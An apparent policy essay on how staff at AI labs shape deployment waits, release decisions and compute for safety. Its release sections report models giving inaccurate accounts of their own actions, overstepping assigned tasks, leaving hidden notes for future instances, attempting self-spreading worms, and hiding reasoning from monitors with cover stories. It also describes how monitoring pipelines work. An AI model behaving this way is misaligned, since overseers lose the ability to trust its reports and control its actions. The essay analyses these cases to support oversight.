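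### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait applies only when staff want to use a new frontier model for capability research. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that security, alignment and safety work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

Amodei wants the law to require much more, including a wait of 60 to 90 days during which new frontier models with significantly greater capabilities could not contribute to research on improving future models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he thinks AI systems can't yet build their successors without human intervention but may be able to soon, and that even a short delay keeps a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. The legislation he outlines would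 also let regulators block internal deployment altogether if they found the risk unacceptable.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei recommends for everyone. The company probably doesn't adopt 60 days now because it would lose ground to rivals that didn't wait, which is also Amodei's argument for a law. The 14-day wait may be most useful as a trial, because Anthropic can find out which projects the rule disrupts and which cases it fails to cover before a legislature writes something similar.

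It is hard to decide when a waiting period before internal use should start, because a company can save many checkpoints during training and might use an early one for research before the final model exists. annawang (2026) proposes a stricter rule in a personal post, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The company would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) of each checkpoint. Nobody could then use that checkpoint for anything except safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90.

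Continuing to train the same weights wouldn't count as use. annawang considered blocking further training too, but thought developers would respond by taking fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example if a harmful model was already causing damage and a corrected one could counter it. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

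This rule would be easier to check than Anthropic's. An auditor would mostly need to know whether anyone had used the checkpoint outside testing. To check Anthropic's rule, the auditor would also need to know what each user was trying to achieve. But until the wait was over, safety researchers could use the new model only for tests, and not for other work such as research on how to control it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested a longer lag in *How to pace the US frontier*, soon after the employees' July letter. Its best guess is that companies should wait about nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. The public would then probably get a model before its developer could use it to build the next one. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

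### Who decides what counts as safety work

Under Anthropic's rule, safety projects can start as soon as the company clears the new model for internal use, but capability research has to wait. Many projects could reasonably be classified as either, so whoever classifies them has real power over when they start. AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two.

OpenAI staff, for example, trained their long-running model to remember instructions better in long sessions, and it became less likely to drift away from what the user wanted. That is alignment work, but it also makes the model much more useful for a week-long research task. Similarly, when Anthropic repairs its reinforcement learning environments, a better scoring program reduces reward hacking, but the next model may also learn more from it. If a new model helped with those repairs during its first 14 days, it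 would already be contributing to its successor.

The rule, as reported, depends on what the research is "aimed at", but a researcher can sincerely aim at safety and still produce a large gain in capability. A stricter version would delay any research whose results would be used to train the next model, whatever its purpose. This would catch more disguised capability work, but it would also delay some of the most useful alignment research. Neither version is obviously better, and the person who drafts the definition has to choose between them.

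Press accounts of the wait don't identify who will classify projects. Presumably the researcher or team lead who starts a project will label it first, because a committee that met every two weeks could take the whole waiting period to decide. That person will often want the newest model, which gives them a reason to choose the safety label. A company could reduce the temptation by treating unclear cases as capability research unless someone outside the team agreed that they were safety research.

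Staff could also keep a short record of borderline projects and the reasons for each label, and let an embedded evaluator read it afterwards. If nearly every disputed project ended up exempt, the evaluator could reasonably say the rule wasn't working. An engineer who proposed such a record would probably affect more projects than one who argued over a single label.

AI Futures Project would instead require companies to publish the code and results of work they count as safety research. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then fund work that also benefited its competitors. But researchers might avoid using the company's real production code if they had to publish it, which would make their safety work less relevant. The group would ideally exempt safety research from its nine-month rule, but would drop the exemption if companies could exploit it too easily.

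### How much a wait slows progress

Anthropic estimated in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months, or 122 days. If a wait of $d$ days stopped progress completely, the share of a doubling lost would be

$$\frac{d}{122}$$

The table applies this to the waits and, for comparison, to Anthropic's postponement of its next pre-training run. The third column shows how much longer tasks would have become over the same period if the trend had held. The last column is based on research with older models continuing at 80% of its normal pace, which is an invented figure.

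| Delay | Upper bound, in doublings | Growth in task length on trend | Loss if research keeps 80% of its pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.11 | 8% | 0.02 |
| Six weeks | 0.34 | 27% | 0.07 |
| 60 days | 0.49 | 41% | 0.10 |
| 90 days | 0.74 | 67% | 0.15 |

The second column gives upper bounds because a wait doesn't stop research. Staff can go on using the previous model, and people still have ideas and run experiments without any model. If they keep up a fraction $r$ of the normal pace, the loss is

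$$\frac{d}{122}(1-r)$$

With $r = 0.8$, the 14-day wait delays work by the equivalent of 2.8 days. Staff could reduce this delay further by saving the work that most needs the new model for day 15. The same reasoning applies to the six-week postponement.

These bounds assume that the new model would only have kept progress on trend. Suppose instead that older models are enough for one doubling every 122 days, and the new one would cut this to 61. A 14-day wait then loses the company 0.11 of a doubling, even though research never stops. The more a new model would speed up research, the more a fixed wait slows the company. AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage of its own rule, because people who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development can support it without expecting to lose much.

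The total delay also depends on the number of models. If each of the three Anthropic training runs that METR dated to July through October had triggered a 14-day wait, the waits would have totaled 42 days, as long as the postponement of pre-training. Waits of 60 or 90 days would have overlapped, and the newest model available for capability research would always have been at least two or three months old. Under the nine-month rule, the model available for that research would be about 2.2 doublings behind the trend and could complete tasks only about a fifth as long as the company's newest model could.

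A wait also gives evaluators time, but Anthropic's 14 days may be too short. OpenAI expects some models to work for days or even weeks without supervision, and an evaluator could watch only two week-long tasks, one after the other, in that time. annawang makes a similar point about problems that involve memory, long tasks or large groups of agents, and thinks the wait should possibly grow as models improve. An evaluator who can show that a serious failure usually appears in the third week of use has a concrete argument for a longer wait.

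## Releasing a model to customers

Staff do most of the work on a release, including choosing the tests and deciding which customers get the model and which features they may use. But they can lose much of their influence if the company sets a launch date before testing begins.

### Choosing tests and finding time for them

Staff have the most freedom at the start, when evaluators choose the tests. A model could stay below every threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and still mislead users about what it had done, so evaluators who worry about this need a separate test for it. Building one can take weeks, so if the launch is close, evaluators will probably reuse old tests. These may be too easy for a newer model, or it may recognise them as tests.

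Time matters even when the tests are good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 long sessions. The chance that evaluators see this at least once in $n$ sessions is

$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

If a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 sessions, a team that runs 300 test sessions a day has a 26% chance of seeing the behaviour after one day and a 95% chance after ten. A team with only one day would most likely report that it had found nothing, even if it were as skilled as a team with ten. If customers then ran a million sessions a day, the model would misbehave in about 1,000 of them.

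OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is an early example of evidence from staff coming too late. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, despite complaints from staff, and had sent out invitations to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the paper. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

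In September 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days on GPT-4o without time to double-check their results. After the launch, an analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's August system card put persuasion just inside the "medium" range, and the company's rules at the time allowed it to release models rated medium. The result might not have stopped the launch, but it came too late for staff to argue about it beforehand.

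The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to test its models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the tests. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Testing earlier helps, but the model tested then isn't quite the one customers will get. Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, according to BNN Bloomberg's *New AI model left hidden notes for itself* (2025). Apollo had seen the model try to write self-spreading computer worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future instances of itself, though it thought these attempts probably wouldn't have worked. Anthropic released a later version with added safeguards and more monitoring, and published Apollo's advice. The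 advice came early enough for Anthropic to act on it, but somebody still had to judge how much of the problem remained in the final version.

By 2026 OpenAI was more willing to delay or abandon a launch. It slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and later abandoned the release of that model's successor. Its new safety review before internal use should also give evaluators an earlier look at each model. But the published Preparedness Framework sets no minimum time for testing, so evaluators who need another week have to ask for it. They will have a stronger case if their report states how many sessions they ran, how rare a failure would have to be for them to miss it, and which tests they dropped for lack of time.

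### Interpreting results and writing the system card

A low score on a capability test may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the test failed to bring it out. Checking for a failed test takes more work, so staff nearing a launch will be tempted to assume the model lacks the ability.

People can also interpret a result differently when it would hurt the company. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, reaching a higher threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. GovAI lists this incentive among the justifications for Anthropic's rewrite of the policy in February 2026. Evaluators may now find it easier to report bad news because it has fewer automatic consequences, but this also gives them less assurance that the company will act on it.

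OpenAI interpreted Astra's results cautiously in August. Internal evaluations over a few days had indicated large advances in coding and cybersecurity. Based on these results and expert assessments, the company concluded one evening that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and it published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It was probably able to act this quickly partly because the evaluators didn't have to prove that Astra was dangerous. OpenAI then spent more than three weeks gathering evidence before it designated the model Critical.

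Staff who draft the system card also control which failures it describes and how prominently. A company usually publishes the card on launch day, so results that arrive late have to go into a later edition. For example, on September 22, 19 days after launch, OpenAI noted in the change log of its GPT-6 Astra system card (2026) that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added an appendix with Astra's performance on the new versions. Publishing such results late is better than not publishing them, but customers had been using the model in the meantime.

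A week later, OpenAI added another appendix, about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. In a product like this, an already released model can run for longer and with less supervision than the original tests covered. Staff who draft the card know what those tests left out, so they are well placed to ask whether a new product needs new tests.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done.

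In some tests, the model had given inaccurate accounts of its own actions. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it also tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. Jain said it had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which didn't identify the evaluations.

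The model was better in other ways, such as being less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. If a model finds another route after losing access to a file, colleagues may disagree about whether this is persistence or a violation. The evaluator who writes the scoring rules has to decide, and so helps determine whether the model passes.

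It is less clear what researchers did beyond running the tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI's own researchers spotted the behaviour. KTVU attributes the halt to safety concerns "voiced by its researchers", which suggests that they argued for halting. But that is a local station's paraphrase, and neither account names a researcher or describes a disagreement.

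Jain announced the decision but may not have made it. The public accounts don't confirm that the case went through the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive, as OpenAI's framework would suggest, or that the board took part. The framework's three kinds of capability don't include deception or overstepping a task, so the "bar" Jain mentioned was probably at least partly a judgement by OpenAI's safety staff.

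Several things may have helped their evidence stop the launch. It was easy to explain to an executive that the new model was worse than the one OpenAI already sold, and the company could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it worked on the problem. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny, with a Senate subcommittee due to hold a hearing on rogue agents that week. It dropped the launch even though its annual developer conference, a natural place to promote a new model, was one day away. In 2024, by contrast, staff had been unable to delay the GPT-4o launch.

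OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but kept the base model, the product of pre-training. It planned to investigate what had caused the regression, keep refining the base model and build future GPT-6 models on it. Reusing the base model is reasonable if the fault came from later training, but OpenAI didn't yet know the cause. It treated the case as separate from the pause in training that same month. There is no public information on whether staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra.

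After a decision like this, an obvious condition for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra's successor is that it passes the two tests Astra did badly on. But if engineers train the successor on very similar tasks, it may pass without having become more honest, so evaluators should hold back some versions of the tests.

### Choosing who gets access

GPT-6 Astra has more alarming cyber abilities than any earlier OpenAI release, but OpenAI still sold it widely by restricting the most dangerous features. On September 3 the model went to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to get it within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explains that the model initially helped only with defensive work such as secure code review. OpenAI blocked advanced uses, including creating exploits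 (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), until it could open them to trusted users.

On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. It also helped them develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Of these, 588 were previously unknown.

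These numbers show why defenders want such a model and why one careless approval could do a lot of damage. Staff who write the vetting rules decide what counts as proof that a customer does legitimate security work. Engineers have to distinguish defensive use from attacks, although both begin with finding the flaw. OpenAI said it would extend access to all approved customers of its Daybreak Red tier over the following weeks. A promise like that can leave reviewers with many applications and little time for each, so it's worth agreeing beforehand that no customer gets access until its checks are finished.

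Vetting customers works best against deliberate misuse. It helps much less when a model misleads its own user, because a vetted customer, such as a bank, would be as exposed as anyone else. This may be why OpenAI could release GPT-6 Astra in stages but shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger cyber safeguards. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes the programme as part of an industry pattern, since Google also reserves a more permissive cyber model for vetted defenders.

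Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility"*, reports that Amodei thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending the company against a critic at the time, and the size of a lead is hard to check. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he also says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a four-month delay is a large competitive setback.

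The benefit was also temporary. By October, Anthropic said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. Defenders in the programme had a few months to find and repair flaws before similar abilities spread, and defenders outside it had less time.

Amodei presented the delay as Anthropic's decision and did not name who proposed it. The engineers who built the cyber safeguards must have had some influence over when the delay ended, because the general release waited for their work. Waiting for safeguards gives a safety team unusual power over a launch, but it also makes the team the obvious one to pressure for anyone who wants to launch sooner. Criteria agreed in advance would make that pressure easier to resist, as they would when staff decide whether to restart a paused training run.

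### Anthropic's hold on general release

Anthropic was holding models back again in November 2026. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that the company had recently paused "the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He gave no end date for the pause. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* makes clear that this decision is separate from the six-week delay to pre-training, although some coverage merged the two. The pause applies to existing models, while the delay concerns a model that Anthropic hasn't started to pre-train.

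A classifier that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next, even if misuse becomes no more common. Let $c$ be the share of dangerous requests that the classifier catches and $h$ the harm from each one it misses. The expected harm per dangerous request is $(1-c)h$. If a new model would do harm $h'$ with each missed request, the new catch rate $c'$ must satisfy

$$(1-c')\,h' \le (1-c)\,h$$

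for the expected harm not to rise. A classifier that catches 99% of dangerous requests would have to catch 99.9% if each miss became ten times as harmful. Engineers could catch more by making the classifier more sensitive, but it would then block more legitimate work. Amodei says that Anthropic's biological safeguards are already so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point. Building a better classifier avoids some of that cost but takes time.

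The decision to hold the model back rested on judgement as well as measurement. Semafor reports that Anthropic's policy now favours flexible responses over a binary trigger, and Amodei's explanation doesn't suggest that a model had crossed a threshold that required the hold. So somebody apparently persuaded the company that its classifiers weren't good enough. That evidence most likely came from the engineers who build the classifiers and the people who try to defeat them, though Anthropic hasn't said who made the case.

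The hold didn't stop Anthropic's sales. Scripps News notes that the company has continued to release models in recent months, and Tech Trenches reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. If Anthropic held back only models it had no urgent plans to sell, it gave up little. Amodei says, however, that the company delayed some launches. Outsiders could judge this better if an embedded evaluator published the original launch dates and the catch rate that would end the hold.

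### Staff who doubt the next models can be released

Some employees think better classifiers won't be enough. Mills (2026) reported in Axios on November 24 that, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. These people said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

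One of the sources' worries concerns the evidence for a release. They said the most advanced models sometimes hid the step-by-step reasoning that monitors read, or gave a "cover story". If so, a model could do well on tests because it is safe or because it has learned what evaluators want to see, and giving evaluators more time would only partly help.

Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely, a much larger demand than delaying a launch. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit first.

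OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic acknowledged that the hardest safety work was still ahead, said it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and cited its delayed pre-training. Neither reply, as Mills reports them, addresses the claim that executives are out of touch. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against that claim, but we can't infer from it how executives would treat a model that earned far more money.

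Two dozen people is a small sample from companies with thousands of staff, and readers can't tell how many work at each company or how Mills found them. Worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. The phrase "many employees" also reflects the sources' impression of their colleagues' views. But people who could lose their jobs for talking to the press have good reason to stay anonymous. More than 1,300 people had already signed July's letter with less secrecy, though that letter didn't claim that particular models were unfit for release.

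The companies could find out how common these doubts are. Anthropic already polls its researchers on how much a model speeds up their work. Before the recommendation goes to executives, an employee could propose an anonymous poll asking the same people whether they would release the model and what evidence would change their minds. The answers would be more useful than a leak, and harder for executives to dismiss as the view of a few unhappy people.

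Some people in the debate want companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell only products built with them, for uses such as science or business. This would keep the models away from customers who might misuse them directly. But as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The model could still misbehave in the company's own systems, a thief could still steal its weights, and staff could still use it to build something more capable. Outside researchers would also lose the chance to find faults the company missed.

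Without a launch, evaluators would also lose the occasion when executives need their results and the company has to publish a system card. If the company never plans to launch a model, evaluators will need to get the same tests and written account required for internal use.

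## Dividing compute and staff between capability and safety work

Tests, monitors and safeguards need compute and people that a company could otherwise use to make its next model more capable. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects the world to have too little compute to meet demand, and suggested that the company with the most compute will win, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. An executive who believes this will probably think that every chip a safety team uses hurts the company's chances of winning.

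### Who hands out compute

Companies divide compute at three levels. Executives split the whole company's compute among uses such as serving customers, research and training the next model. Teams and projects then get quotas. Day to day, engineers and scheduling software determine which jobs run first. Most of the public evidence is about quotas at OpenAI.

In an episode of the Core Memory podcast, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, described how he sets research priorities. Every one to two months, he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet. They show the roughly 500 people in research what the priorities are partly by how they allocate compute. Chen said that researchers are very creative in trying to make "backroom deals" for chips. He also said that exploratory research uses more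 compute than training the models that result from it, so researchers have a lot of compute to compete for.

Even senior staff can struggle to get compute. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report published in the Irish Times, describes researchers applying to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, asked for more compute and staff to study how models could keep learning from new data. People close to him said that leadership refused and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thought another approach was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026.

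Chen rejected the report's account that the company was neglecting long-term research, which he said still received most of the company's compute. Both accounts could be accurate if most of that research concerned language models. The teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators also felt short of resources, so executives who refuse a safety team's request for resources aren't necessarily hostile to safety. They may rank the project low because it doesn't fit the main plan.

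| Level | Who decides | What a team lead or researcher can change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide split | Executives | Little directly, but a technical requirement can commit the company to spending compute on safety | OpenAI's monitoring rules |
| Quota for a team or project | Senior research executives | They can argue for a higher rank or ask for extra compute, and may lose | Chen's account; The Irish Times |
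| Daily priority among jobs | Probably team leads and the engineers who run the chips | The order of their own jobs, and sometimes which team's work goes first | Mostly inference |

One case gives some support to the last row. After OpenAI tightened security in August 2026, many jobs involving its Astra model had to wait until engineers moved them to safer computing environments. OpenAI wrote that it was moving safety and alignment jobs first. Executives may have chosen this order, but somebody closer to the work had to identify which jobs qualified, and those jobs ran while others waited.

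### The promise of 20% of compute

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike called this "not a small amount", quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

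The team lasted ten months. Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever's departure, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, who numbered about 25.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never received anything close to 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request "flex" compute for new projects between budgets, but leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published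 research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't respond to his questions. But Leike had publicly complained about the shortage, which makes the report more credible.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI had already broken its promise when it closed the team. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year followed by most of the total at the end. The table compares these readings under two invented assumptions, that OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and that this doubled every year.

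| Reading of the promise | Units in year 1 | Units in year 4 | Share of OpenAI's compute in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 17 | 2.1% |

Under all three readings, the team's share of OpenAI's compute is small by the fourth year, because the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023. This limit was easy to miss, and a South China Morning Post headline described the project as taking a fifth of OpenAI's compute power.

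Under the last reading, OpenAI could have provided 1% in the first year without breaking its promise. There was also a research reason to wait, because the team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a person before using vast amounts of compute to run it at scale. But Kahn's sources said the team wanted more compute immediately and couldn't get it. OpenAI then closed the team more than three years before the promised period ended. It could still argue that it had pledged the compute to the problem and not to the team, since it had expected many teams to contribute.

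### Why nobody could enforce it

OpenAI's announcement set no schedule for delivering the promised compute, so Leike could never point to a missed instalment. It didn't provide for an auditor, so the public learned about the shortage only when he resigned and his colleagues talked to a reporter. It also didn't put anyone in charge of the compute. Sutskever and Leike led the research but had to request chips from executives who wanted them for other work.

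This left the team dependent on Sutskever's standing. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. He voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 and did not return to work after Altman was reinstated. Five sources said the team's problems got worse after this, but another said it had been short of compute from the beginning. If that source was right, even a co-founder with a board seat failed to get the compute the company had publicly promised, and a mid-level team lead should expect to do worse.

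A promise of compute to a safety team would be easier to enforce if it set a number of chip-hours for each quarter, let the team lead spend them without further approval, and allowed an embedded evaluator to publish how many the team had used. A team of 25 might not be able to use a fifth of the company's compute, but the company could let other teams borrow the unused hours. Someone offered a job leading a safety team would do best to ask for these terms before accepting, while the company still has to persuade them.

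OpenAI also lost safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left the company, estimated in August 2024 that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of future, human-level AI remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) notes that others still worked on the safety of current models, and that some former Superalignment members were doing similar work on other teams. Like the more recent figures, this estimate therefore depends on which work counts as safety.

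### What the 2026 figures measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both moved resources to safety in 2026, after the incidents that also led them to pause training. Chen reportedly told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had moved 5 to 10% of its compute to safety. Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to safety work, and later dozens more people. In late November it announced it was reassigning more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

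| Company's figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% | Compute promised over four years, as a share of what the company had secured by July 2023 | How much each year, and for which team |
| OpenAI, 2026: 5 to 10% | Compute moved to safety | Which work counts as safety, and for how long |
| OpenAI, August 2026: about 20% | The cost of monitoring, relative to the inference compute monitored | How much of the company's compute this covers |
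| Anthropic, 2026: about 150, then dozens, then over 100 | People changing jobs | The total number of safety staff, and how long the moves last |

The companies reported all of these figures themselves, and the figures are hard to compare. For example, 5% of OpenAI's compute in 2026 could be more than the total it promised in 2023. With the invented doubling above, OpenAI would have 800 units in the year from July 2026. Five per cent of that would be 40 units, twice the 20 units promised over four years on the less generous readings.

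The monitoring figure is the easiest to misunderstand. A headline such as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, used could suggest that monitoring takes a fifth of everything OpenAI has. But OpenAI's 20% refers to inference compute, which is what a model uses to produce output, and only in the processes being monitored. Suppose those processes use 30% of the company's compute, an invented figure, and that all of it is inference. Monitoring then costs

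$$0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.06$$

or an amount equal to 6% of the company's total. If a third of the compute in those processes went to updating the model's weights, which isn't inference, the cost would fall to 4%. OpenAI also says that the cost varies substantially between kinds of training and testing.

Six per cent falls within the range Chen gave. If his figure includes monitoring, OpenAI could have moved 5 to 10% of its compute to safety while giving alignment researchers hardly any more for their own experiments. Monitoring may well be the better use of the compute after the events of July, but it catches bad behaviour in today's models, whereas Superalignment was meant to find ways of controlling much more capable ones. A researcher considering a job at OpenAI could ask how much of the increase is available for experiments.

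Anthropic's figures count people who moved, so they don't show whether safety has become a larger part of the company. If Anthropic hired 200 capability researchers in the same months, safety could have ended up with a smaller share of its research staff. The effect on capability work also depends on which teams people left, since moving product engineers probably slows the company's products more than its next model. Those engineers may need time to learn safety work, though many safety tasks, such as building secure sandboxes and misuse classifiers, are ordinary engineering.

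Headcount has also become a poorer guide because AI agents now do so much of the work. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Imagine a company with the same average and 1,000 researchers, 100 of them in safety, and count a day of an agent's work as equal to a day of a person's. If each safety researcher has enough compute for only one agent-workday a day, then the safety team supplies

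$$\frac{100 \times (1+1)}{1000 \times (1+3.1)} = \frac{200}{4100} \approx 4.9\%$$

of the total work, though it has 10% of the people. A company that moves staff to safety without giving them as many agents as their colleagues have has moved less than it appears.

Counting safety staff is harder still when a company doesn't keep them separate. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026, as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, was leaving. The merger could help safety researchers by putting them closer to the large training runs. But the person who argues for their compute could now also be responsible for capability research, and so have to argue against part of their own organisation.

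### How much a team of ten could expect

Shlegeris assumed that his ten worried employees would have 3% of their company's compute. In the discussion of his essay, one reader began with their share of the research staff. If the company has 1,000 researchers,

$$\frac{10}{1000} = 1\%$$

The reader then lowered the estimate to about 0.3%, because safety teams tend to use less compute per person than teams that train large models, and because the company would presumably value the work of the ten less than other research. Otherwise, its other researchers would already be doing that work.

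Another participant, who had argued for the 3%, replied that the ten might get more than their headcount suggests, because some of their projects, such as monitoring how staff use a model, would look reasonable to colleagues who didn't share their worries. The sceptical reader thought even a well-chosen ten would get about 1%. A third participant thought 3% would probably be more than OpenAI had promised Superalignment.

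The Superalignment episode supports the lower estimates. That team's requests failed even though it had famous leaders and a public promise. But the difference between 0.3% and 1% may matter less than it seems, because the sceptical reader thought ten people could do useful safety work with 0.3%. For instance, they could test safeguards on existing models or write a monitor for other people to run, but they couldn't repeat a large training run to see whether a different method made the model more honest.

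### Making safety work useful or cheap

A team can run more experiments on a fixed compute quota by reducing the compute each one uses. Halving the compute per experiment allows as many extra experiments as doubling the quota would. A team lead can almost always try this because no executive has to agree.

Cheaper methods can also change the company-wide split, because executives are more willing to require something they can afford. OpenAI's monitoring begins with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every fragment it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute and examine the whole sequence of actions. Let $a$ be the cost of the detectors as a share of the compute monitored, $f$ the fraction of that compute in the work they pass on, and $b$ the cost of an investigation relative to the work under investigation. The overhead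 is then

$$a + fb$$

Suppose the detectors use 5% as much compute as the work they monitor and flag 5% of that work for investigation, and each investigation uses three times as much compute as the work it examines. The overhead is $0.05 + 0.05 \times 3 = 0.20$, or 20%. The total resembles OpenAI's figure, but the inputs are invented. If an engineer improves the detectors so that they flag only 2% of the work and still catch the same problems, the overhead falls to 11%. In the example where monitored processes use 30% of all compute, this saves 2.7% of the company's total compute, nine times what the sceptical reader expected the team of ten to get.

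But the engineer's team may not keep the savings. The company could use them for capability research, so before showing executives the new figure, it makes sense to propose another use, such as monitoring processes that nobody watches yet. Someone also has to check that the improved detectors still catch the same problems, because the easiest way to cut the cost is to investigate less.

OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, if the model is at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The compute spent on monitoring therefore grows with the work being monitored, and the safety team doesn't have to request it again every quarter. The promise of compute to the Superalignment team lacked this advantage. Executives can still weaken the requirement, but they would have to change a published rule, which is more conspicuous than refusing a request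 for chips.

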